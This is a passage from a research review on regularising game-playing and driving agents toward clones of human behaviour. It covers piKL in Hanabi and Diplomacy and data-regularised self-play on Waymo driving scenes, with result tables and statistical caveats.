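Even the heaviest penalty in the table allowed a large improvement without any loss of accuracy. At λ = 10, the odds of a mistake that loses 20 points fall to exp(−2), or about 0.14, of their original value, while the odds of one that loses half a point fall only to 95 per cent. The agent therefore avoids many large mistakes but still makes most of the small ones. Jacob and colleagues saw this in the games they examined, where the search was particularly good at preventing the loss of all three lives and otherwise kept the human signalling conventions.

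Part of the improvement comes from how badly the clone plays when it samples its actions. When everyone takes the most likely action instead, the clone scores 19.72, and search scores 21.98 at λ = 10, 23.72 at λ = 0.5, and only 19.98 without a penalty. The search assumes that the partner follows the clone, which is no longer true when two unpenalised players both move far away from it.

### Training a better model of people

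Hu and colleagues used the same kind of search to build a human model that plays better than a clone. Their method, piKL-IL, has four steps:

1. Train a clone on the human games.
2. Train a second network to guess a player's hidden hand from the history of the game, using games that the clone plays with itself.
3. Generate 250,000 new games with regularised search. Each player draws its own λ from a range centred on 1, 2, 5 or 10, and the clone is the reference for all of them.
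4. Train a new network to imitate these games, with the centre of the range as an extra input.

The steps can be repeated, but one round was enough in Hanabi. The finished network can imitate players of different strengths, because lowering λ makes it play better but less like the clone. Hu and colleagues then trained another agent, piKL-BR, as a best response to this human model. The table gives average scores over 5,000 games for each setting.

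| λ given to the human model | With itself | With piKL-BR |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.81 | 22.99 |
| 5 | 22.06 | 23.10 |
| 2 | 22.36 | 23.20 |
| 1 | 22.66 | 23.34 |

The original clone scored 19.72 when paired with itself, so even the version with the heaviest penalty improved on it by about two points. Lowering λ from 10 to 1 added another 0.85 points, many times the standard error of about 0.05. This supports the view that a heavy penalty preserves some of the clone's mistakes.

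The table doesn't show how well these models would play with other partners. In self-play both players use the same network, so a lower λ could raise the score either through better play or through small changes in the meaning of hints that both copies share. The scores with piKL-BR don't resolve this, because that agent trained with this same human model. The table also includes no λ below 1, so it doesn't show how light the penalty can get before it causes problems.

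### Predicting others with one weight and acting with another

A single λ may not suit both of an agent's tasks. The agent needs a λ large enough to preserve human habits when it predicts what people will do, but it may need a much smaller one to choose good actions for itself.

Bakhtin and colleagues use separate penalties for modelling players and for choosing the agent's own action in DiL-piKL, the version of piKL-Hedge that draws the penalty strength λ from a distribution. During planning, each simulated player draws a new λ in every round. The higher the value, the more the player acts like the clone and the less it favours the best available action. In their main Diplomacy agents, the four values from 0.0001 to 0.1 were equally likely on most turns. The agent then chose its own action with λ = 0.0001, while the other simulated players still expected it to behave like a typical member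 of the population.

The mixture also makes different predictions from any single λ. Suppose the clone makes a mistake 95 per cent of the time in some position, and half the players have λ = 1 while half have λ = 0.1. If the mistake costs 0.8 points, the mixture predicts it 45 per cent of the time, as does a single λ of about 0.25. If the mistake costs 2 points, the mixture's prediction falls only to 36 per cent, while the single λ's falls below 1 per cent. An agent that plans with the mixture can therefore expect most costly errors to become rarer without ruling them out.

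Bakhtin and colleagues argue that this is better than training a best response to the plain clone. The clone makes serious blunders more often than people do, so a best response to it may depend on blunders that opponents don't make. When each agent played in a pool of other programs, their two agents trained with DiL-piKL scored 29 and 28 per cent, while the best response to a clone scored 18 per cent. The comparison favours their method somewhat, because five of the eight other agents in the pool also used DiL-piKL.

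In Hanabi, piKL-BR follows the same principle. Its partner in training is the human model with λ between 1 and 10, but its own λ is only 0.1. It uses Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, and picks the action with the highest

Q(a) + λ · ln clone(a)

If the clone takes one action a thousand times as often as another, the rarer action must be worth about 0.7 points more before the agent chooses it. The penalty therefore determines the agent's choice when actions have similar value, but rarely prevents an important correction.

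Some penalty is still useful because the partner is a fixed network with its own weaknesses. An unpenalised best response might learn a strange hint that makes this network play slightly better but would confuse a person. Hu and colleagues suspected that their comparison agent, an unpenalised best response to the original clone, had exploited its partner in a similar way. It averaged 23.19 with that partner, nearly as much as piKL-BR averaged with a much stronger one. When piKL-BR plays with people, Hu and colleagues add a search with λ = 2 and piKL-BR as the reference, to catch serious errors in unfamiliar positions.

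### Improving the reference instead

Another remedy is to give the agent a reference that makes fewer mistakes. In *Optimal Behavior Prior*, Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) assume that people's actions are usually closer to optimal than to random. They train a network by self-play in many different Overcooked kitchens, then train it further to predict human actions. Because the network has already learned the basics of the task through self-play, it can use the human data to learn how people depart from optimal play.

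Human models built this way handled kitchens that were not in their human data. In tests with simulated people, agents trained alongside these models cooperated better than the alternatives. Agents trained alongside ordinary clones did worse than plain self-play agents. Yang and colleagues suggest their models would also make better references for regularised search, though their experiments use the models only as training partners.

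One risk of this approach is that the model may keep habits it learned in self-play, including private conventions, where human data are scarce. A penalty toward the model would then preserve those conventions too. The risk should be smallest for skills that any competent player needs, such as how to avoid losing a life, and greatest for signals whose meaning is arbitrary.

### Does the penalty prevent generalisation or pass on the clone's faults?

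With too strong a penalty, an agent may learn that another action is better in a new situation and still take the clone's action, because the penalty outweighs the difference. In that case the training has generalised, but the agent doesn't act on what it learned. The phrase "prevent the policy to generalise" can obscure this, because it suggests that the agent fails to learn what to do in new situations.

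Most of the evidence fits this second description. Even with heavy penalties, regularised Hanabi agents scored higher than their clones in self-play, so the penalty limited their improvement over the reference without preventing it. In the search experiments of Jacob and colleagues, the estimated values come from simulations that don't depend on λ until the players' actions change the course of the game. Raising λ from 1 to 10 therefore lowers the score mainly because the agent uses those estimates less.

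A strong penalty could also prevent an agent from learning enough. An agent that almost never departs from the clone gets little experience of other actions, so its value estimates for them may stay poor. Unstable training is another possible cause, based on robot experiments by Rudner and colleagues. To separate these explanations in Hanabi, researchers could use the value estimates of an agent trained with a strong penalty in a search with a weaker penalty. If the agent then played rare positions well without further training, it had already learned enough, and the penalty was holding it back.

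In either case, the harm depends on the reference policy as well as on λ. Pulling an agent toward a policy that played every position well would do little damage at any weight. Clones trained by Dizdarević and colleagues on 1,000 two-player games matched 46 per cent of held-out human moves, while those trained on the full collection matched 67 per cent. A weight that is safe with the better clone may be too heavy with the weaker one. Their ablation used the same clone for all eight agents, so we can't tell from it how far the harmful range of λ would shift with a different reference.

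## Do regularised agents work better with real people?

Most of the evidence so far comes from games between programs, and some of the programs that stood in for people were themselves trained with regularisation. Two studies from overlapping teams at Meta AI tested regularised agents with people, one in Diplomacy and one in Hanabi. In Diplomacy, the regularised agents did much better than an agent trained by self-play without human data. In both games, they also scored slightly higher than an unregularised agent trained alongside a clone of human players, but chance could explain those differences.

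### Six Diplomacy agents

Diplomacy is played on a map of 75 provinces, 34 of which are supply centres, and a player who controls 18 centres wins outright. Everyone starts with three or four centres and the same number of units. On each turn, players order every unit to hold, move, support another unit or carry an army across water. Units can also support a rival's units, and players seldom get far without such help. In the no-press game, players can communicate only through their orders, so a player might support a neighbour's unit simply to show goodwill. If nobody wins outright, each player's score is the square of their number of centres divided by the sum of all players' squares. Three survivors with 17, 10 and 7 centres would score 66, 23 and 11 per cent.

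In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues compared six agents with the same network design. The reference clone learned only from the moves of the higher-rated half of players in about 46,000 online games. The table shows how the agents trained and how they scored in games with other programs. Each score has a standard error of 1 percentage point.

| Agent | Starts from | Other players in training | Penalty in training | Score among programs |
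|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Random networks | Copies of itself | None | 13% |
| DNVI | Clone | Copies of itself | None | 15% |
| DNVI-NPU | Clone | Copies of itself, with the clone suggesting moves | None | 20% |
| BRBot | Clone | The clone | None | 18% |
| Diplodocus-High | Clone | Copies of itself | λ of 0.01 or 0.1 | 28% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Clone | Copies of itself | λ of 0.0001 or 0.1 | 29% |

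The Diplodocus agents use DiL-piKL, the method described earlier that draws λ at random. BRBot is a best response to the clone, like the Overcooked agent that Carroll and colleagues trained with a cloned partner.

To produce the scores in the table, the researchers filled all seven seats at random from a pool containing the agent under test and eight others, and ran 1,000 games for each agent. All eight others relied on models of human play, so the scores reflect compatibility with human-like programs as well as skill. Most of them also used DiL-piKL, which may have helped the Diplodocus agents.

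Starting from human play made little difference on its own. DNVI scored only 2 points more than DORA, about 1.4 times the standard error of the difference. DNVI-NPU, in which the clone continued to suggest the moves, scored another 5 points higher without any KL penalty. Both Diplodocus agents scored at least 8 points more than DNVI-NPU. An older program that only imitated people scored 6 per cent, but it had a different network, so its low score isn't entirely the result of staying close to human play.

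### Human moves during training

The researchers also tested several agents at intervals during training. They measured each agent's score against six copies of HedgeBot, a planning program built on human games, and how often the agent's policy network ranked the human player's move first in about 630 held-out games. All the agents used the same search against HedgeBot, so differences in score came from what their networks had learned.

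DORA and DNVI diverged from human moves as training went on. DNVI had started as a clone of human play, so it lost human habits it once had. Diplodocus-High's score against human-like opponents improved considerably while its accuracy on human moves stayed high. DORA and DNVI did far worse on both measures, so in this case the unregularised agents became less human-like without becoming stronger against those opponents.

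The high accuracy of Diplodocus-High comes partly from its design. Its policy network learns to predict simulated players whose λ is either 0.01 or 0.1, and in earlier experiments by Jacob and colleagues, a λ of 0.1 preserved the clone's accuracy. About half of the network's training examples therefore came from players that stayed close to the clone. Diplodocus-High's score against HedgeBot is more informative, because the design did not guarantee an improvement.

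The penalty was much more useful in training than in play. Networks trained only on human games scored barely higher in the mixed pool with a regularised search than with an unregularised one. Networks trained with DiL-piKL gained a lot from the same change. Bakhtin and colleagues attribute the agents' success partly to better estimates of who is winning, since training with DiL-piKL assumes fewer blunders than a plain clone makes. These estimates matter most in positions that one side can hold only by defending accurately.

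### The Diplomacy tournament

The researchers then ran a tournament in which 62 people played 200 games. Each game had six people and one agent, and DORA, BRBot and the two Diplodocus agents played 50 games each. The players knew that one of their opponents was a program but not which one. They received an hourly wage instead of prizes, which reduced the incentive to collude.

The ranking covers the 43 participants who played at least five games, including the four agents. It uses Elo ratings that adjust for the strength of the opponents and the country each participant played. An equal share would be an average score of 14.3 per cent.

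| Agent | Rank | Elo | Average score ± standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 181 | 27% ± 4 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 152 | 26% ± 4 |
| BRBot | 6 | 119 | 23% ± 4 |
| DORA | 32 | −20 | 13% ± 3 |

One person ranked between the two Diplodocus agents, with an average of 25 per cent over 13 games. Two people averaged more than either agent, but one played only one game and the other only two.

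Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the standard errors are too large to show that Diplodocus is better than the best human players, or to distinguish it clearly from BRBot. Diplodocus-High's lead over DORA is 14 points, or 2.8 times the standard error of the difference, so it's unlikely to be due to chance. Its lead over BRBot is 4 points, only 0.7 times the standard error. For a 4-point lead to be twice its standard error, each agent would have had to play about 400 games, eight times as many as it did.

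DORA fared worse than the agents that used human data, but its score of 13 per cent was still about the same as an average participant's. Diplomacy also rewards tactical skill that doesn't depend on anyone's cooperation, so an agent with unfamiliar habits can still earn points. In Hanabi, where the whole team shares one score, such habits would probably do more damage.

The tournament did not include DNVI, the Diplomacy agent whose training most resembles that of the unpenalised agent in the Hanabi ablation. Both began by imitating human play and then trained without a penalty for departing from it. The evidence that such agents drift from human play therefore comes from held-out moves and games with programs, rather than the tournament.

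The two Diplodocus agents provide the only comparison of different weights in play with people. Both used a λ of 0.1 for half of the training mixture. For the other half, one used 0.0001 and the other 0.01, and their average scores were almost the same. This suggests that the exact value may not matter much, at least when half of the mixture uses 0.1. But both agents used positive weights, so the comparison can't show what happens with no penalty or a very heavy one.

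### What expert players noticed

A high score in Diplomacy can come from cooperating with people or from taking advantage of them. To learn how the agents played, the researchers asked three experts to review games from the tournament. Each expert saw seven games per agent, one as each country, without knowing which agent was which.

All three chose one of the two Diplodocus agents as the strongest, and one of the two as the agent they would most like to cooperate with. They agreed on little else about the pair. Two considered Diplodocus-Low very strong or exceptional, while the third called it "very weak". Their opinions of Diplodocus-High's cooperation ranged from low to very strong.

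The experts agreed more about DORA, which all three considered a poor player. One wrote that it "seems to misjudge what humans are likely to do", citing a game in which DORA, playing Turkey, repeatedly expected Russia not to attack. DORA had trained only against copies of itself, so it could not learn how people respond to a slight. The experts' comments support the explanation that mismatched expectations, not only weak tactics, held DORA back.

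BRBot also drew criticism, despite scoring nearly as well as Diplodocus. One expert said it signalled friendship to every other player at once, which made the signals uninformative. Another noticed support orders that made no sense, including some that seemed to invite other players to take BRBot's own centres. BRBot may have learned such orders by exploiting the clone, as Hu and colleagues suspected of their comparison agent in Hanabi, but the Diplodocus researchers didn't check whether these orders make the clone more cooperative.

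The experts' reviews therefore show a clearer difference between Diplodocus and BRBot than the scores do, but they are the opinions of three people who each saw a different set of games.

Even the regularised agents didn't always follow human habits. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which includes accounts from professional Diplomacy players, describes how Diplodocus repeatedly chose strategies that experienced people usually avoid. When playing Germany, traditionally a land power, it built a navy early. It also gave up areas people would consider vital in order to push into positions that were easier to defend.

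Such choices are to be expected, because after the first turn the agents chose their own moves with a λ of only 0.0001. At that weight, they are as likely to choose an order that the clone considers a thousand times less likely than the usual one if it is worth just 0.0007 more, on a scale where the whole game is worth 1. The penalty on the agents' own moves therefore had little effect except when moves were almost equal in value. The agents stayed compatible with people mainly because they expected the other players to behave like people. On the first turn they used a λ of 0.01, which made their openings more varied and more human.

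Meta's later agent Cicero, which also used piKL in its planning, played the full version of Diplomacy, in which players exchange messages. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) reports that Cicero scored more than twice the human average in an online league and ranked in the top 10 per cent of those who played several games. This shows that a regularised agent can do very well among people, but the league didn't include an unregularised version of Cicero, so we can't tell how much the penalty helped.

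### Playing Hanabi with strangers

Hu and colleagues tested an agent called piKL3 in Hanabi. It combines the improved human model and the lightly regularised best response described earlier with a search during play that corrects serious errors. They compared it with an unregularised best response to an ordinary clone, but not with an agent trained purely by self-play.

The first trial had 56 testers, recruited through social media, a board game site and Hanabi discussion groups. Each tester played with both agents and with a human expert who had played Hanabi for more than 500 hours, in random order. Players couldn't chat or agree on conventions beforehand, and random usernames hid who was human. The agents also paused for longer when a decision was close, so that their speed wouldn't give them away. A team that lost all three lives scored zero.

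| Testers | With a human expert | With the unregularised best response | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (56) | 14.54 ± 1.47 | 16.73 ± 1.27 | 17.18 ± 1.28 |
| Newcomers (2) | 0 | 0 | 10.00 ± 7.07 |
| Beginners (17) | 9.12 ± 2.65 | 14.82 ± 2.42 | 14.47 ± 2.63 |
| Intermediate (23) | 14.57 ± 2.27 | 19.48 ± 1.64 | 18.52 ± 1.79 |
| Experts (14) | 23.14 ± 0.60 | 16.93 ± 2.41 | 19.29 ± 2.14 |

The two agents' overall averages don't differ significantly. Over all 56 testers, piKL3's lead of 0.45 adds up to about 25 points, and the two newcomers account for 20 of them. Among the 40 beginners and intermediate players, the unregularised agent scored slightly higher. piKL3 did better with the experts, by 2.36 points, but with only 14 games per agent, that difference could also easily be due to chance.

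Both agents averaged higher scores than the human experts did with the same testers. This lead is also uncertain, since piKL3's 2.64-point advantage is about 1.4 times its standard error if the two sets of games are treated as independent. Each tester played with all three kinds of partner, so comparing scores within each tester could give a more precise estimate.

The results by skill level show that how well an agent plays with people depends heavily on whose conventions it has learned. Human experts averaged 23.14 with expert testers but only 9.12 with beginners. Their average with expert testers was higher than either agent's with any group. Hu and colleagues explain that experts have settled on a few well-known systems, which make them predictable to one another. The agents learned from games on BoardGameArena, a general board game site where few of those experts play. A reference policy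 based on these games represents a broad mixture of players, so an agent regularised toward it may play better with that mixture than with experts.

### Repeated games with experts

The researchers expected piKL3 to have a bigger advantage with strong players, because its human model plays better than a plain clone. To test this, they invited experts to play up to 20 games each, alternating between the two agents. This time the experts knew which agent they were playing with, and they earned 60 cents for every point.

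| | Unregularised best response | piKL3 | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 111 | 113 | – |
| Average score | 21.21 ± 0.59 | 22.23 ± 0.52 | 0.097 |
| Perfect games | 22.52% ± 3.96 | 31.86% ± 4.38 | 0.058 |

Hu and colleagues consider these results suggestive but of limited statistical significance. The evidence is a little weaker than the p-values suggest. The averages and standard errors in the table reproduce those p-values only if the tests were one-sided, meaning that they tested only for an advantage for piKL3. Two-sided tests, which allow for a difference in either direction, would give about 0.19 and 0.11. Each expert also played many games, so the games aren't fully independent.

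Even a real advantage wouldn't necessarily come from the penalty. piKL3 differs from the other agent in three ways: it trained with a better human model, its training included a light penalty, and it searches during play. The researchers couldn't run enough games to test these parts separately. The search alone could account for much of the difference in average score, because it prevents disasters, and one fewer zero in every 22 games would add a full point to the average. The higher share of perfect games is harder to explain this way, since a game rescued from disaster seldom ends with all 25 points.

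The unregularised agent, which had no penalty for departing from human play, also did well, averaging more than 21 points with experts, who might be expected to notice strange hints. As in the hint game, training with a partner that already used human conventions rewarded the agent for learning them. The harm from leaving out the penalty therefore seems to depend on the training partner.

The trials in Diplomacy and Hanabi provide even less evidence about penalties that are too strong, because neither included a plain clone or a heavily regularised agent. The evidence that a heavy penalty preserves a clone's mistakes comes from self-play, held-out moves and games between programs. People might respond differently to such an agent, perhaps because they find its mistakes familiar and can allow for them.

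### Trials from 2025 and 2026

Most of the more recent trials with people addressed other questions, and none compared different weights. The largest in Hanabi, the 2025 study by Siu and colleagues with 241 people, left out piKL3 because its developers hadn't released it, citing difficulties with the human data they had purchased. Siu and colleagues also point to a weakness that agents trained on human games may share. Records of people playing with people probably don't include how someone behaves after losing trust in a program, so neither a clone nor an agent regularised toward it can learn to respond to that change.

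In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), 94 people played Hanabi with another person, a rule-based agent and a reinforcement learning agent. The study aimed to develop questionnaires about how cooperative a partner seems. Such questionnaires could also help test regularised agents.

Several trials paired people with agents in Overcooked. Zhang and colleagues had 73 people play with six agents, none of which used a human reference. The agent that had trained with varied partners in varied kitchens scored highest, both with people and with a clone that stood in for them. In *CooT* (2025), 36 people played eight consecutive rounds with each agent, and half preferred the one that adjusts to its partner based on earlier rounds. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) tested agents with 20 people in five kitchens. The agent that had trained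 on a planned sequence of kitchens beat the others in all but the hardest. These trials show that agents can become better partners through other methods, but without a regularised agent for comparison, they can't show whether a penalty would have worked better than those methods or improved them further.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used human data differently, and in a different game, in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination*. A pedestrian and a driver approach the same crossing, and each wants to cross first. Players lose points for changing speed and far more for colliding. The researchers recorded 3,456 encounters between people and compared the successful ones with the failures. In successful encounters, the order became clear early, one side claimed priority while the other gave way, and the side with the better position or speed usually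 went first.

The researchers put these three principles in a language model's instructions and trained a small, fast policy to copy its decisions. In live games, people paired with this policy scored 43 per cent more than pairs of people, and nearly four times as much as people paired with a policy copied from the same model without the principles. But they scored only 12 per cent more than people paired with a policy that simply put avoiding collisions first.

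Yang and colleagues also trained clones on the recorded encounters, and none of them matched the policy that used the principles. The clone trained only on the smoothest encounters did worse than those also trained on less successful encounters. The researchers suggest that it never learned to recover when coordination began to fail, a weakness that a strong penalty can pass on to an agent. However, the clones played only with other programs, and no agent was penalised for departing from a clone. The trial therefore shows that explicit rules drawn from human behaviour can help an agent work with people, but not whether they work better than regularisation.

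## Does the pattern hold in simulated driving?

The trials with people in Diplomacy and Hanabi were small. Driving researchers have more data on human behaviour, in large collections of recorded traffic, and four studies have used these to test agents trained with a human reference. Agents trained without a reference drive in ways that fit badly with recorded drivers, and a light penalty corrects much of this. There is less evidence about heavy penalties because the studies mostly used light ones. None of the studies tested an agent on the road with real drivers.

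### Driving among recorded people

Drivers rely on conventions about which side of the road to use, who goes first at a junction and how much space to leave. The reward in these studies has no term for following them. An agent typically earns a point for reaching its destination and loses up to a point for a collision or for leaving the road. In self-play, the agent can learn to squeeze through narrow gaps because the copies of itself that it drives among leave just enough room.

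Most of the tests use the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which contains nine-second traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo. The agent controls one car and has to drive it from its recorded starting point to its recorded endpoint. All the other vehicles follow their recorded paths, whatever the agent does. Researchers can also run the same scene with copies of the agent driving every car. The road and starting positions are the same in both versions, so if the agent crashes more often among the recorded drivers, it is probably because they don't behave like its copies.

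The recorded drivers can't react to the agent, which can make the test too harsh or too lenient. A recorded car may hit a slow agent from behind where a real driver would have braked. But an odd manoeuvre might startle a real driver into swerving, while a recorded car won't swerve in response.

### The first driving study

Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, trained a behavioural clone on 30 minutes of human driving and used it as the reference for agents trained on 200 scenes. Their objective has the same form as the one in the Hanabi ablation. They also trained some agents in traffic where only one car was learning and the rest replayed recordings. The table gives results for 10,000 unseen scenes.

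| Agent | Reached goal, recorded traffic | Left the road, recorded traffic | Collided, recorded traffic | Collided, copies of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 44.0% | 19.1% | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| Self-play, no penalty | 67.4% | 7.0% | 27.3% | 8.9% |
| Self-play, λ = 0.06 | 76.3% | 9.3% | 14.7% | 6.4% |
| Trained in recorded traffic, no penalty | 71.7% | 10.3% | 19.5% | 13.2% |
| Trained in recorded traffic, with penalty | 72.7% | 11.9% | 11.4% | 10.3% |

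Without a penalty, the self-play agent's collision rate tripled when it drove among recorded drivers instead of copies of itself. The clone collided about equally often in both kinds of traffic, so recorded traffic doesn't seem much more dangerous for a driver with human habits. Among recorded drivers, the regularised self-play agent collided about as often as the clone but reached its goal far more often.

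Training among recorded drivers also reduced collisions, even without a penalty. This agrees with the results in Overcooked and Hanabi, where training with a human-like partner gave some of the benefit of a penalty. The agent trained with both recorded drivers and a penalty had the fewest collisions.

The self-play agents differed most where drivers had to coordinate. In the training scenes, 73 per cent of the recorded vehicles never crossed another vehicle's path. Where paths did cross, the unpenalised agent collided 40 to 65 per cent of the time. The regularised agent's collision rate stayed within about 8 percentage points of its own self-play rate, however many paths it crossed. Cornelisse and Vinitsky watched the agents in 50 scenes and concluded that the regularised agent kept more distance from other cars and drove more like the people around it.

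The researchers tried nine values of λ from 0.001 to 0.2 and judged 0.06 the best overall. At that weight, the average deviation from the recorded human paths was 60 per cent lower than without a penalty, while the share of goals reached fell by about one percentage point. Agents left the road more often as λ increased, which the researchers attribute to agents imitating the clone's worse actions. The sweep may not have reached a heavy penalty. At λ = 0.2, the ratio λ/(1 − λ) is 0.25, compared with 2.3 at the top of the range in Hanabi, though the two games use different rewards.

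Cornelisse and Vinitsky repeated the training with ten random starting points on a smaller set of 50 scenes. When driving among copies of themselves, the regularised agents collided in 5.0 per cent of cases on average and the unpenalised ones in 3.3 per cent, so the penalty seems to bring no benefit in self-play. They didn't report the same check for recorded traffic, but the gap there, nearly 13 percentage points, is much larger than the variation between runs in self-play.

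### Half an hour of human driving

These agents trained for only 140 million steps, which took five days, and were still improving when training stopped. In 2026, Cornelisse and colleagues used a much faster simulator to train their spiced self-play agents for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving. They kept λ at 0.075 and varied the amount of human driving used to build the reference from 10 minutes to 30 hours.

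The agents were tested in 10,000 unseen scenes with recorded traffic. A trip succeeds if the car reaches its goal without colliding or leaving the road. A collision counts as the agent's fault if the other vehicle was in front and the agent was moving toward it.

| Human driving in the reference | Successful trips, clone | Successful trips, agent | All collisions | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
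|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96.7% | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 24.2% | 94.1% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 37.1% | 96.8% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 53.8% | 97.3% | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 66.6% | 97.6% | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% |

With 30 minutes of human driving, at-fault collisions fell by two-thirds. SMART, an imitation model trained on the whole dataset and then fine-tuned in simulation, caused collisions in 1.6 per cent of scenes and completed only 65 per cent of its trips. A small human reference combined with a lot of self-play therefore worked better than imitation with about 2,500 times as much human data.

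But the penalty hardly changed the share of successful trips, which was 96.7 per cent for the unpenalised agent and 96.8 per cent for the agent with the 30-minute reference, because the penalised agent left the road more than twice as often. It may have learned to leave the road from the clone, as the agents in the 2024 study seem to have done. The off-road rate falls slightly as the reference improves, which fits this explanation, but the differences are within the reported margins of error.

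The agent with the 10-minute reference had more collisions in total than the agent with no reference, even though it caused fewer. Subtracting the at-fault collisions leaves a rate of 2.5 per cent with 10 minutes of data, 1.3 per cent with 30 minutes, and 0.6 per cent with either 30 hours or no reference. In some of these remaining collisions, a recorded car may have run into a slower agent from behind. Driving at a human-like pace probably doesn't fully explain them, since the agent with the 30-hour reference had no more of them than the agent with no reference. A clone trained on 67 short scenes may also lead the agent to slow down or turn where other drivers wouldn't expect it.

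The regularised agent's at-fault collisions were also milder. Cornelisse and colleagues estimated how much each impact would change the agent's velocity, a common indicator of injury risk. The change exceeded 15 miles per hour (6.7 metres per second) in 23.3 per cent of the unpenalised agent's collisions and 2.0 per cent of the regularised agent's. The largest change was 14.8 metres per second for the unpenalised agent and 7.4 for the regularised one.

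The exact percentages need some caution. The paper reports that 23.3 per cent of the unpenalised agent's impacts exceeded 15 miles per hour and 61.6 per cent exceeded 5, which would make the average change at least 2.4 metres per second. The reported average is 2.1, so the figures can't all describe the same set of collisions. The 2.0 per cent also corresponds to only about one collision.

Agents trained among recorded drivers did even better on this test, with at-fault collisions in 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of scenes. But they did worse than the self-play agents when copies of one policy controlled every car. Cornelisse and colleagues suggest that self-play makes agents more robust because the other drivers react and keep changing during training.

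### Why the unpenalised agent drives too fast

The unpenalised agent reached its goal in 3.8 seconds (38 steps) on average, while the regularised agents took 6.4 seconds (64 steps). The recorded drivers usually had nearly the full nine seconds to reach the same point.

The reward explains much of the agent's hurry. Training discounts later rewards by 1 per cent per step, so a goal reached after 38 steps is worth 0.99³⁸, or about 0.68, and one reached after 64 steps is worth about 0.53. The slower pace reduces the agent's reward by almost a quarter. People want to arrive on time, but they also value comfort and don't try to arrive as early as physically possible.

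This drift is caused by a missing reward, so separate runs without the penalty should all learn to drive too fast. The light penalty only partly corrected the speed. Developers could instead add the missing preferences to the reward, as in GIGAFLOW, a self-play system with nine separately tuned reward terms.

The penalty also brought the agent's path closer to the recorded driver's. The unpenalised agent was on average 13.3 metres ahead of or behind the driver along the route, and 2.4 metres to one side. With the penalty, these distances fell to 5.6 and 1.3 metres. The regularised agent also followed other vehicles at a greater distance and gave way at junctions more often.

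The 2024 and 2026 studies both tracked the divergence from the clone during training. It kept rising without a penalty and stayed low with one, although the two kinds of agent became about equally good at reaching their goals. The distances from the recorded paths are more direct evidence of how strange the driving became, because a KL divergence with the reference first also rises when an agent puts more probability on its most likely action, even if people would choose that action too.

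Cornelisse and colleagues also measured realism with the score from the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. An agent drives through each scene many times, and the score reflects how probable the real driver's speed, acceleration and distance from other objects would be among those simulated drives. The score also accounts for collisions and departures from the road. The unpenalised agent scored 0.680, and the agent with the 30-minute reference scored 0.725. Larger references did not improve the score further.

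Other scores help put this gain in context. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) applied the same measure to driving in Singapore. Random actions scored 0.41, constant speed 0.61 and the recorded human paths 0.86. They found that even human driving scores differently from one city to another, so small differences between studies mean little.

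The score also has known faults. Chang and colleagues describe a scene in which the recorded driver turned into a car park and the agent drove straight on. The agent got a low score for its use of the map, even though it stayed on the road. In other scenes, sensor errors made the recorded car appear to collide, so an agent that drove safely scored lower. A higher realism score is therefore evidence that an agent drives more like the recordings, but not necessarily that it drives better.

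### More roads, and traffic that reacts

Part of the unpenalised agent's trouble with recorded drivers came from training on too few road scenes, rather than from lacking a human reference. Cornelisse and colleagues trained agents on between 10 and 50,000 scenes. Adding scenes required only maps and vehicles' start and end positions, with no extra human driving for the reference. Without a penalty, the rate of collisions with recorded traffic fell from 25.2 per cent with 10 scenes to about 2 per cent with 50,000.

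Training on more scenes also narrowed the gap between how agents drove with copies of themselves and how they drove among recorded people. With 50,000 scenes, the difference in at-fault collision rates was 1.5 percentage points for the unpenalised agent and about 0.2 points for regularised agents. Some of the apparent failure to understand other drivers therefore comes from a lack of experience with varied roads and traffic.

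The researchers also picked 200 difficult unseen scenes in which the recorded car's path crossed many others. They ran these scenes with recorded traffic and with cars controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model, a set of rules that keeps each car at a safe distance from the one ahead. The table gives the share of trips with an at-fault collision. The penalty used the 30-minute reference.

| Training scenes | Recorded traffic, no penalty | Recorded traffic, penalty | Rule-based traffic, no penalty | Rule-based traffic, penalty |
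|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.2% | 34.6% | 42.8% | 33.1% |
| 100 | 29.9% | 18.0% | 28.9% | 16.8% |
| 1,000 | 7.6% | 5.9% | 5.8% | 4.4% |
| 10,000 | 4.1% | 2.4% | 3.2% | 3.5% |
| 50,000 | 4.9% | 2.6% | 3.8% | 2.8% |

The penalty prevented the most collisions when the agent had trained on few roads. In that case, a light penalty helped the agent handle new situations, probably because the clone supplied sensible habits that the agent hadn't had enough experience to learn. A heavy penalty would be more likely to prevent generalisation when the agent has had enough experience to improve on the clone.

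With plenty of training scenes, the benefit was smaller in rule-based traffic. With 50,000 scenes, the agent without the penalty completed 89.3 per cent of trips there, and the agent with it completed 89.0 per cent. Rule-based cars react to the agent, so they may make room for one that drives unlike a person. They also don't follow all the conventions of human drivers, so an agent gains less by knowing those conventions. Neither kind of simulated traffic both reacts and follows human conventions, as real drivers do.

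The comparison is also weak evidence for small differences, because the paper lists only one random seed for training. In the difficult scenes with recorded traffic, the agent with the 3-hour reference caused more collisions than the one with the 30-minute reference for every number of training scenes tested.

### How good does the reference have to be?

The clones in spiced self-play drove poorly. The one trained on 30 minutes of data completed only 37 per cent of its trips, yet an agent regularised toward it completed 97 per cent. As in the earlier Hanabi example, a light penalty let the agent correct the clone's serious mistakes.

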